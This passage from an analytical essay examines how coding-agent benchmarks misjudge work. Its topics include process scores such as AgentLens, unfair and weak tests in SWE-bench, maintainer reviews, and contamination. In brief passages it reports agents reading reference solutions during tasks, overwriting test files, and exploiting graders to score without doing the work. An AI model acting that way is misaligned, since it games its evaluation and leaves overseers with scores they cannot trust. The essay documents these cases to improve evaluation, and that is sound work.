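2. It merges five passing runs of the same task into a branching reference. Runs share a path while their actions match, and split where they differ. Two actions can match without being identical, for instance if they read overlapping lines of a file. The reference never includes the run that AgentLens is scoring.
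3. It measures how much of the reference the new run covers, whether the steps come in a similar order, and how often the agent goes backwards or blindly repeats an edit.
4. It combines these measures into a score from 0 to 100. A passing run is Ideal at 70 or above, Solid from 47 to 70, and Lucky below 47.

The labels are fairly reliable. Five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 actions and reached a consensus on 192. The program's label matched the consensus for 93.8% of those 192.

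A small example shows how the scoring works. An online shop ignores discount codes, and two agents have fixed the bug in different files. Merging their runs gives this reference:

```
search "discount" -> read cart.py -+-> edit cart.py -> run tests
                                   |
                                   +-> read prices.py -> edit prices.py -> run tests
```

A third agent reads `cart.py`, edits it and runs the tests, which fail. It then reads `prices.py`, edits `cart.py` again and, without rerunning the tests, submits a patch that happens to be right.

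The upper path is the closest match. The new run covers three of its four steps, missing only the search. Its coherence is

(forward moves) / (forward moves + backward moves) × (1 − blind retries / all moves).

A forward move goes to a later stage, such as from exploration to implementation. The run has three forward moves, one backward move (from verification to exploration) and no blind retries, so its coherence is 3/4. The table shows the whole calculation.

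| Measure | Value | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the closest path covered | 3/4 | 25 | 18.8 |
| Coherence | 3/4 | 25 | 18.8 |
| Share of the reference's stages reached | 3/3 | 18 | 18.0 |
| Similarity in the order of stages | 3/5 | 12 | 7.2 |
| Structural alignment, which combines the share of the path matched in order (3/4) with the share of the run's own steps that match (3/5) | 0.67 | 10 | 6.7 |
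| The run passed | 1 | 10 | 10.0 |
| **Total** | | | **79.4** |

The run counts as Ideal, although the agent never tested the edit it submitted. The run gets credit for verification because the agent ran the tests once, on an earlier edit that failed. Real runs and references are much longer than in this example, but the scoring has the same weakness there. It measures how closely a run resembles the reference and how orderly it is, and a run can do well on both without checking that the final patch is correct.

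### Lucky Passes by type and by model

Sahoo and colleagues scored runs by eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of the 1,136 passing runs, 229 (20.2%) were Ideal, 785 (69.1%) were Solid and 122 (10.7%) were Lucky. A program then sorted the Lucky Passes into five categories.

| Category | Runs | What the program looks for | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | A short run with no wasted steps and no verification | 3.2 |
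| Brute force | 42 | Blind retries, loops or thrashing | 35.6 |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | Little overlap with the reference's implementation | 12.1 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | A very long, unfocused search | 50.4 |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | Everything left over | 15.5 |

The models' rankings by pass rate and by the average quality of their passing runs differ widely.

| Model | Lucky share of passes | Quality of passes (rank) | Pass rate (rank) |
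|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 66.2 (2nd) | 87.9% (1st) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 67.4 (1st) | 86.8% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 56.7 (6th) | 77.3% (3rd) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 19.4% | 56.1 (7th) | 64.6% (4th) |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.2% | 54.7 (8th) | 59.9% (5th) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 15.3% | 58.3 (5th) | 45.9% (6th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6% | 59.2 (4th) | 42.9% (7th) |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 63.4 (3rd) | 34.9% (8th) |

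GPT-4o climbs five places, from last to third. The models keep the same order on the 22 tasks that all eight solved at least once, so the climb is probably not mainly due to GPT-4o solving only the easier tasks, where a tidy run is more likely.

The patterns also differed by model. Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 minimal runs, in which the agent made a quick edit and stopped. GPT-4.1 produced all five cases of excessive exploration. In one, it fixed a Django bug with a one-line change, ran the tests successfully at step 43 and then spent 57 more steps reading the same directories.

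The 10.7% isn't comparable with Cao and colleagues' rates of corrupt success, because AgentLens detects unusual or disorderly ways of working, while their rates cover runs that broke rules or misinformed customers.

### Are Lucky Passes really lucky?

Without the 15 "divergent but valid" runs, the Lucky share falls to 9.4% of passes. The 41 incomplete fixes are ordinary false accepts, and removing them too leaves 66 runs, or 5.8% of passes.

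Even these corrected figures depend on categories that a program assigned. The program labels a run "divergent but valid" if the run fits no other category, and "incomplete" largely because the run overlaps little with the reference. It could therefore label a complete fix "incomplete" if the fix takes an unfamiliar route.

One run on Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation, shows how a sound run can get a low score. The agent reproduced the bug, fixed it and tested the fix. It scored 37 because it covered only 11.3% of a 53-step reference path. The run had 14 steps, so it could have covered at most 26% of that path.

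Other Lucky Passes are hard to explain. On a task from the Python library requests, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug but never edited the source code. GPT-4.1 spent 34 steps searching and reading, also without an edit. Both runs passed, which should be impossible because SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests fail on unchanged code. Either the logs are missing an edit or the test results are unreliable. Either way, these runs aren't good evidence that a careless process produced a correct patch. This task accounts for 16 of the 122 Lucky Passes.

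Sahoo and colleagues describe Lucky Passes as runs with loops, blind retries, missing verification or steps in a chaotic order. But all five kinds of wasted effort that AgentLens detects were more common in Ideal runs. A regression loop appeared in 47.6% of Ideal runs, compared with 18.0% of Lucky ones. Blind retries were about equally common in both groups, though they wasted 11.4 steps in a Lucky run and 2.7 in an Ideal one. They also give missing verification as a reason for the low score in 94.3% of Lucky Passes, yet 65 of the 122 Lucky Passes contain some verification.

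The cutoff of 47 has a weak basis too. AgentLens calculates a separate score to tell passes from failures, with 35% of the weight on whether each stage comes at the usual time. A threshold of 46.4 on that score best separated passes from failures in 278 earlier runs. The researchers rounded this up to 47 and applied it to the quality score in the table above, which ignores timing and gives every run 10 points for passing. They didn't report how the share of Lucky Passes would change with a different cutoff.

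A threshold that separates passes from failures would be a questionable way to identify Lucky Passes, even on the score it came from. If the score separated passes from failures perfectly, every pass would be above the threshold and there would be no Lucky Passes. The passes below it are classification errors. Some may be lucky, but others may be there only because the score is imperfect.

AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen passing run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AgentLens reached 0.766. A simpler method, which compares each run with individual passing runs and keeps the best match, reached 0.805. Sahoo and colleagues prefer the merged reference because it shows where a run left the known paths, which is useful to a developer diagnosing a problem. Neither figure measures how well the method separates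 lucky passes from sound ones. To measure that, people would have to judge a sample of passing runs without seeing the scores.

The reference may also contain lucky runs. In 30 of the 47 tasks, at least one of the passing runs was Lucky. When the researchers rebuilt the references without these runs, the Lucky share rose from 8.3% to 9.2% and the ranking of models didn't change. (The share started at 8.3% rather than 10.7% because this experiment used a different selection of reference runs.) This suggests that the Lucky runs AgentLens can detect have little effect on the results when they are included in the references. It can't rule out a flaw that most passing runs share, because AgentLens would treat that flaw as normal.

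The scores don't show how many of the 122 passes were lucky in the sense used here, with a correct end state that the agent's process did nothing to ensure. An agent that reads the faulty line, understands it and corrects it in four steps may have had good reason to think the patch was right, even without running a test. An agent that tries ten patches and stops when a thorough test passes also has good reason to stop. Of the 42 brute-force runs, 25 included some verification, but a count of test commands doesn't show whether the tests were any good.

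### Comparing a run with a plan

A tester can avoid some of these problems by not learning the reference from passing runs. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Graphectory, which turns each run into a graph of its actions and labels each action as finding the bug, patching it or validating the patch. It compares the order of these phases with the plan in the agent's instructions and looks for patterns such as repeated failed edits. A lucky run can't contaminate this reference, but the method also has no examples of how agents have solved the particular task.

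Graphectory was applied to 4,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. In two successful runs on the same Django task, the agents produced nearly the same patch. One agent made several failed edits but tested its fix. The other edited the file once and submitted the patch without running any test. Graphectory flags the second run for skipping validation, while a score based mainly on wasted steps would rank it above the first.

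Unresolved runs generally had larger graphs and more loops. The difference wasn't statistically significant for Claude Sonnet 4, which examined more code and ran more rounds of tests even when it succeeded. Difficult tasks also lead to longer runs. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports that longer runs can appear more or less successful depending on whether researchers compare tasks or agents. Extra steps can reflect confusion, care or a hard problem, so a process score should at least compare runs on the same task, as AgentLens does.

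### Does a poor process predict later failure?

The case for process scores would be much stronger if agents with low-scoring passes failed more often afterwards. The most direct test would pair passing runs by the same model on similar tasks, one Ideal and one Lucky, and run the model again on both tasks and on close variants of them. Sahoo and colleagues didn't do this. Their published data include nearly five runs per model and task on average, so a first step could be to check whether a model with a Lucky Pass on a task fails its other attempts at that task more often than a model with an Ideal pass.

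Comparing the models gives little support for such a link. The model with the better passing runs has the higher pass rate in 15 of the 28 possible pairs and the lower pass rate in the other 13. With only eight models, this is weak evidence either way.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents which call tools in a similar sequence each time they repeat a task are also more likely to get it right. But similar sequences only show consistency, and an agent can consistently repeat a bad process.

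Liu and colleagues tried changing the process by monitoring agents during their runs, warning them when a run seemed to be going wrong and blocking attempts to submit a patch without validating it. On 86 cases that had been problematic in repeated runs, this raised the resolution rate by 11.9% on average. Skipped steps and unproductive loops therefore probably cause some failures, although the warnings also included advice, such as to run tests that reproduce the bug, which may have contributed to the improvement. The experiment did not measure what happens after a lucky success.

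Another way to test process scores is to train models on passing runs of different quality. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, scored passing runs on features such as whether the agent narrowed its search and whether its actions matched its stated intentions. They trained copies of one model on 1,024 runs each and tested them on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training runs | Tasks resolved |
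|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| Lowest scores | 21.8% |
| Random selection | 24.8% |
| Highest scores | 27.6% |

Training on the lowest-scoring runs seems to have made the model worse, even though all the training runs had passed. The result needs repeating because the researchers trained only one model per group. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores on this benchmark can vary by several points between identical runs, so the 2.8-point difference between the highest-scoring and random groups could be chance. The 5.8-point difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring groups is more convincing.

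Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, found a smaller benefit. Han used a smaller model that could solve almost no SWE-bench tasks, so the study measured how well it predicted the text of runs it hadn't seen. With 500 or 1,000 training runs, choosing the best ones reduced the prediction error by less than 1% compared with a random choice. With 2,000, the reduction was 3.6%. However, this was on test runs that Han had chosen for their high scores on the same quality measure used to choose the training runs. On a more random set of test runs, the two ways of choosing training runs gave almost identical errors (0.3943 and 0.3939). The model may only have learned to imitate the style of run that scores highly on that measure.

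Li and colleagues' result suggests that a low-scoring pass is a poor example to learn from, which matters to developers who select training data by outcome. Neither training experiment shows that the agent behind such a pass will fail next time, so the result is less useful to someone choosing between finished agents.

An unusual run can still help a reviewer decide what to check. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, asked AI reviewers to find problems in patches written by coding agents. They found 23.03% of the problems on a reference list when they had only the patch and the surrounding code, 25.87% when they also had the full run, and 30.35% when they worked from an organised map of the run. A language model had written the reference list by comparing each patch with a reference solution, so some of the "problems" may have been harmless differences.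 The full run helped in only four of the six combinations of coding agent and review tool.

In one of these runs, an agent gave the Python library cattrs a new way of converting data, and wrote that the new code would still respect users' custom conversion functions. To check this claim, the reviewer registered a custom function that always returned 999 and ran the new code, which returned 1 instead. The reviewer got the idea for the test from the agent's message, but only the test proved that the patch was wrong. *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance* (Ullrich, Siebert et al., 2026) proposes using runs this way, to choose which decisions deserve scrutiny, because a trajectory alone can't establish that a decision was justified.

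## Where benchmark design still fails

Most of the methods so far make graders stricter, because a check on the end state passes too many runs that should fail. A grader can also be too strict and reject correct work. Coding benchmarks have both faults, and recent attempts to repair them have uncovered more of each.

### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because many tests in the original SWE-bench were unfair. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Scores rose quickly at first, but in the six months before February 2026 the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

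OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. They judged 82 of the tasks (59.4%) to be flawed. In 49 of these, the tests require specific code details that an agent has no reason to choose. In 26, the tests check for features that the task description omits. The remaining 7 have various other faults.

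One task involves pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of it. Users wanted the diagrams to reflect type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which their tests import by name. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to remove such tasks from the original SWE-bench, but neither their filter nor the three experts caught this one. In a sympy task, the developers had fixed three issues at once. The description mentions only one, but the tests cover all three, so agents often make the requested fix correctly and still fail.

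Applying the 59.4% rate to all 500 tasks would overestimate how many are flawed. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks it audited because a model kept failing them, and tests that reject correct patches are one cause of such failures. If the engineers were right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are flawed. The audit did not cover the other 362.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. In July 2026 it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, which worked as follows:

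1. An automated filter read each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, with access to the code and the ability to run the tests. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
3. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. They had to form their own view before they looked at the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

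OpenAI estimates from this that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The estimate would be more reliable if the engineers had also reviewed a few dozen tasks that the filter did not flag. That would have shown how many broken tasks the filter missed and how readily engineers call a task broken when they are looking for faults.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed a name that the tests require, remembered the original fix, or passed because the tests check too little.

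### Tests that check too little

The two reviews of SWE-bench Pro disagreed most about weak tests. The agents and the researcher named low test coverage as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks (about 30), while the engineers did so in 9.4% (about 69). Even the higher figure looks small compared with the result in SWE-ABS, where stronger tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 97 of 150 tasks (about 65%) from the same benchmark.

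The difference is partly definitional, because OpenAI's figure includes only tasks where the engineers chose weak tests as the main fault. But an audit that starts from failed runs will also tend to miss weak tests, because they don't cause runs to fail.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 10 have tests that are too strict, 10 have tests that are too weak and 80 are sound. An agent fails 9 of the tasks with strict tests, 2 of those with weak tests and 20 of the sound ones. An auditor who reviews the 31 failures will find 9 strict tests and 2 weak ones, and may conclude that strict tests are the main problem, even though the benchmark has 10 of each.

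OpenAI's February audit had this design. Both of its named fault categories describe tests that demand too much, and it had no separate category for tests that demand too little. The July audit was better because its filter read the tests as well as the failures, and weak tests had their own category. Still, the engineers saw only what the filter had flagged, so the 9.4% is probably too low. Weak tests are harder to spot because the log of a wrongly passed run looks like any other pass, while a failed run comes with an error message that points to the unfair test.

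If designers repair a benchmark only where agents fail, they remove false rejects but leave false accepts in place, so the benchmark gets easier with each round. Model developers also have more reason to investigate failures, which lower their scores, than passes. The obvious remedy is to review a random sample of passing patches as well.

### Patches that pass but that maintainers would not merge

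METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, recruited four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's grader. For each patch, the maintainers decided whether they would merge it or ask for changes, and gave their main reason. METR did not tell them which patches came from an AI.

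Maintainers are strict and don't always agree with each other, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its patches merged would score 50%. After this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the grader's pass rate, compared with 34.9 points without it.

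These two figures imply that the grader passed about 58% of the models' attempts and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%. Dividing 23% by 68%, the acceptance rate for human patches, gives 34%, which is 24 points below 58%. The result depends quite heavily on that baseline, which comes from only 47 patches. With so few patches, the true acceptance rate could easily be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points, substantial even at the lower end. METR notes that its margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

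The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one pytest maintainer took part in the study, so some of that difference may reflect one person's taste.

Only some of the rejected patches were false accepts. Maintainers rejected some because they did not fix the issue or because they broke other code, and better tests could have caught those. They rejected others for poor code quality, such as being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. Those patches may still work, and SWE-bench's tests were not meant to check code quality. Maintainers rejected far more of GPT-5's patches for this reason than patches from Anthropic's models. The 24 points therefore reflect both the grader's mistakes and a requirement that the benchmark doesn't have.

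The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing mergeable patches. The reviews were also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers were looking at old issues without their usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the human patches. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for current models.

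METR's calculation assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that the grader rejects. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the grader had rejected a valid patch. Adjusting for that case hardly changed METR's results. This result and OpenAI's finding that most of the frequently failed tasks have unfair tests can both be true, because an agent's patch can be wrong even when the test is unfair, and a patch that works may not be good enough to merge. The findings could also differ because the 31 patches weren't a random sample.

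### Grading by the maintainer's standard

Cognition, a company that sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn the maintainer's decision into a grader. As Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe it, maintainers of well-known open-source projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria themselves, and spent more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are "blockers", which would stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and the rest get a weighted score. The grader uses several methods:

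- It runs tests of whether the patch works. If the agent has chosen different function names from the reference solution, a language model can adapt the tests to fit, which deals with cases like `get_annotation`.
- It runs the agent's own tests on the original, unrepaired code, where they ought to fail. A test that passes there can't detect the bug.
- It checks whether the patch changes files or lines that it had no need to touch.
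- A language model judges readability and whether the code follows the project's conventions.

Before a task goes into the benchmark, its author tries to pass it with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and checks whether it fails. This puts equal effort into finding false accepts and false rejects, which neither of OpenAI's audits did.

It is hard to decide which unstated requirements are fair. In one task, the agent has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning in a program. For one warning that is several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the same place. The output is identical, but the patch fails a blocker because a later change to `LOG_WARNING()` would affect only the first line. Many experienced programmers would agree with the maintainer.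 But the test rejects a patch that behaves correctly, and OpenAI's auditors might have called it too strict. OpenAI's July audit and Cognition use much the same standard, whether an agent could reasonably infer the requirement from the instructions and the surrounding code, but people will disagree about which requirements meet it.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the task description mentions a bug in one place and similar code nearby has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in Cognition's results at 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. A patch that clears every blocker scores between 70% and 100%, so a score of 45.5% means that between 45.5% and 65% of the patches cleared them all.

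In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, because reviewers kept finding mistakes in the originals, including a security hole. Any method that treats a gold patch as correct therefore risks relying on a flawed one.

Cognition's evidence for its own grader is weaker. Lu and colleagues report an 81% lower rate of false accepts than SWE-bench Pro in one passage and 81% fewer errors of both kinds in another, and both figures come from the company's own analysis. A repeat of METR's study would be more convincing, with maintainers who did not help write the criteria reviewing a sample of passing and failing patches.

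### Remembered answers

SWE-bench's tasks come from public code, so a model may have seen the fixes in training. To find out, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the gold patch and 15 turns to vary its approach. A second model judged how much the answers revealed, and in the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not leaked the solution. All three models reproduced parts of the gold patch or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced the new pattern that a Django fix uses to check usernames.

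This establishes that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many of their passes depended on it, because a model that remembers a fix might also have been able to work it out. Stronger evidence comes from tasks that nobody should be able to pass. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning mentions the parameter and roughly which version of Django introduced it. OpenAI counted 31 solved tasks that it had considered almost impossible, though a few may have been good guesses. Those 31 account for 6.2 points on a benchmark of 500 tasks, about as much as the top score had gained in the previous six months.

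Unfair tests and memorized solutions distort benchmark results more together than separately. An agent that works out a correct fix for the Django task but chooses its own parameter name fails, while one that remembers the name the developers chose passes. The test gives the first agent a false reject and the second a lucky success, so a buyer who relies on it would rank the two in the wrong order.

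### Retrieved answers

Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) presented the benchmark as a remedy for contamination, built from code that models had not yet seen. This partly worked, as OpenAI's probe found fewer and milder cases of contamination than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete gold patch. But agents could still look up solutions during the task. VentureBeat reported on an audit by Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE. The audit found that agents had access to the reference solutions while they worked, and that Claude models had been reading them.

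In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, replaced its selection of hard SWE-bench Pro tasks with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. The version history in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives no reason for the change, but OpenAI's audit can't have been the cause because it came later, in July. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, people wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks and their tests for the benchmark, using real projects but not problems that somebody had already solved. This makes DeepSWE attractive because there is no original fix to remember or look up, at least until solutions appear online. In October, Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode.

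Designers have tried three defences, and each has a drawback. The simplest is to cut the agent off from the internet, as Epoch AI does in *SWE-bench Verified*. The agent can still use answers it memorised in training, and the test no longer matches how most people use agents.

Another approach is to let agents go online and inspect what they did there. In Artificial Analysis' version of FrontierCode 2.0, a program scans each run and gives it zero if the agent fetched the project's own solution. A language model decides the less clear cases. For Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, a language model reads every run that passed. Its instructions sensibly allow an agent to read a library's documentation and work out a solution from it, but not to copy the solution, even if the agent rewrites the copy afterwards. An agent that searches for the answer, finds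 nothing and then solves the task itself keeps its pass. These process checks target copied solutions, which are one kind of lucky success. Remembered answers are harder to catch, because remembering leaves no tool call in the trajectory. The Terminal-Bench check can still catch some of them, since it also disqualifies an agent that submits a required value it never computed. But a remembered patch can look just like one that the agent worked out.

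Keeping tasks secret protects against both memorized and retrieved answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October that 60% of its general Intelligence Index now depends on benchmarks with private tasks or answers, including FrontierCode 2.0. But outsiders can't check secret tasks for mistakes. METR, SWE-ABS and PatchDiff could all expose faults in SWE-bench because anyone can download its tasks and run its tests. If a FrontierCode blocker is unfair, only Cognition and the few people it gives access to will find out. Developers of private benchmarks could reduce this problem by publishing retired tasks or letting an outside auditor see a random sample.

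### Graders within the agent's reach

An agent may also be able to interfere with the grader. In SWE-Lancer, for example, it could overwrite the test files. In April 2026, researchers at Berkeley reported that agents could exploit the graders of several prominent benchmarks to score highly without doing the tasks.

The general remedy is to grade the work somewhere the agent can't change anything. Version 4.1 of Terminal-Bench runs the agent's code during grading as a separate process with restricted rights. The same update corrected some graders that had rejected valid solutions. Artificial Analysis also publishes the share of attempts that passed and then lost their score because the agent had interfered with the grader or copied an answer. It publishes this rate for an agent only after a language model has reviewed every passing attempt, but it doesn't say how many violations the model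 misses.

### What fuller testing costs

Many of these remedies multiply the work, as do metamorphic variants and repeated runs. The table shows what different plans would cost for a 100-task benchmark, using Bhardwaj's estimate of $5 to $15 per complex run.

| Plan | Runs per agent | Cost per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Each task once | 100 | $500 to $1,500 |
| Each task four times | 400 | $2,000 to $6,000 |
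| Five variants of each task, four times each | 2,000 | $10,000 to $30,000 |
| Five variants of each task, 24 times each | 12,000 | $60,000 to $180,000 |

The five variants include the original task. The plan with 2,000 runs is enough for conclusions about the benchmark as a whole. Each variant gets 400 runs, enough to detect a difference of about 7 points in the average score, given Bjarnason and colleagues' figures for typical variation. But the plan can't settle whether an agent's success on a particular task was lucky. Even a fall from 90% to 55% on one task takes about 24 runs of each version to detect reliably, which is why the last row is included.

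Checking the process takes extra work. A language model can read 2,000 transcripts, but somebody has to check the model's judgments. If a person needs ten minutes per transcript, reading them all would take more than eight working weeks. Writing good tasks also takes a lot of time. At 40 hours each, the 132 tasks in FrontierCode 2.0 took over 5,000 hours of expert work, not counting any variants.

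A leaderboard has to test many more candidates than a company choosing an agent, which has only a few. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* covers 65 models, and each currently needs 966 runs (three attempts at each of 322 tasks from three benchmarks). Running five variants of each task four times each would raise that to 6,440 runs per model, or about 420,000 in total.

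### One number on the leaderboard

Readers mostly see a single figure for each agent. Artificial Analysis' coding index is the plain average of the scores on its three benchmarks, so an agent that scores 70, 50 and 30 ties with one that scores 50 on each. An attempt also scores zero if the agent refuses the task on safety grounds and stops, so the index doesn't distinguish a refusal from a botched patch. Artificial Analysis publishes the separate scores, the refusal rate, the cost and the rate of disqualified passes on the same page, and advises people to read the index alongside the breakdowns. But ranking agents requires one number for each, and the index doesn't show whether an agent passes the same task every time or only occasionally.

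Metamorphic tests have started to appear in public rankings, though not yet for coding agents. Artificial Analysis has an index of models that make decisions about documents and similar material. One of its six parts checks whether a model sticks to its decision when the options are reordered or reworded, or when the question is negated.

Benchmark designers have good reason to keep relying mainly on simple outcome scores. Anyone with the tasks can rerun the tests and get nearly the same verdicts, whereas a language model's verdicts depend on which model is judging and what instructions it gets. Tests are also easier to repair. As Lu and colleagues point out, every solution is either correct or incorrect, so a designer can look at each wrong verdict and fix the test that produced it. With a graded list of criteria, the designer has to compare solutions and decide whether the better ones score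 higher. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis moved one of its benchmarks towards simple outcome scores by ending partial credit and requiring every criterion to be met for a pass.

Outcome scores also let agents work in ways that nobody foresaw, and they leave money for more tasks. With four repeats each, 2,000 runs would cover either 100 tasks in five variants or 500 different tasks. The 500 tasks give a better estimate of the average outcome score, as long as someone can afford to write them. But they can't correct the ranking when some agents have more lucky successes than others, as on τ-bench's retail tasks.

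Whether outcome scores are enough therefore depends on how the results will be used. A leaderboard that tracks rough progress across 65 models can reasonably rely on them, provided it publishes an estimate of how often its graders are wrong. A company about to let an agent charge its customers' cards has more at stake, and $10,000 to $30,000 per candidate is a modest price for finding out how the agent gets its results.
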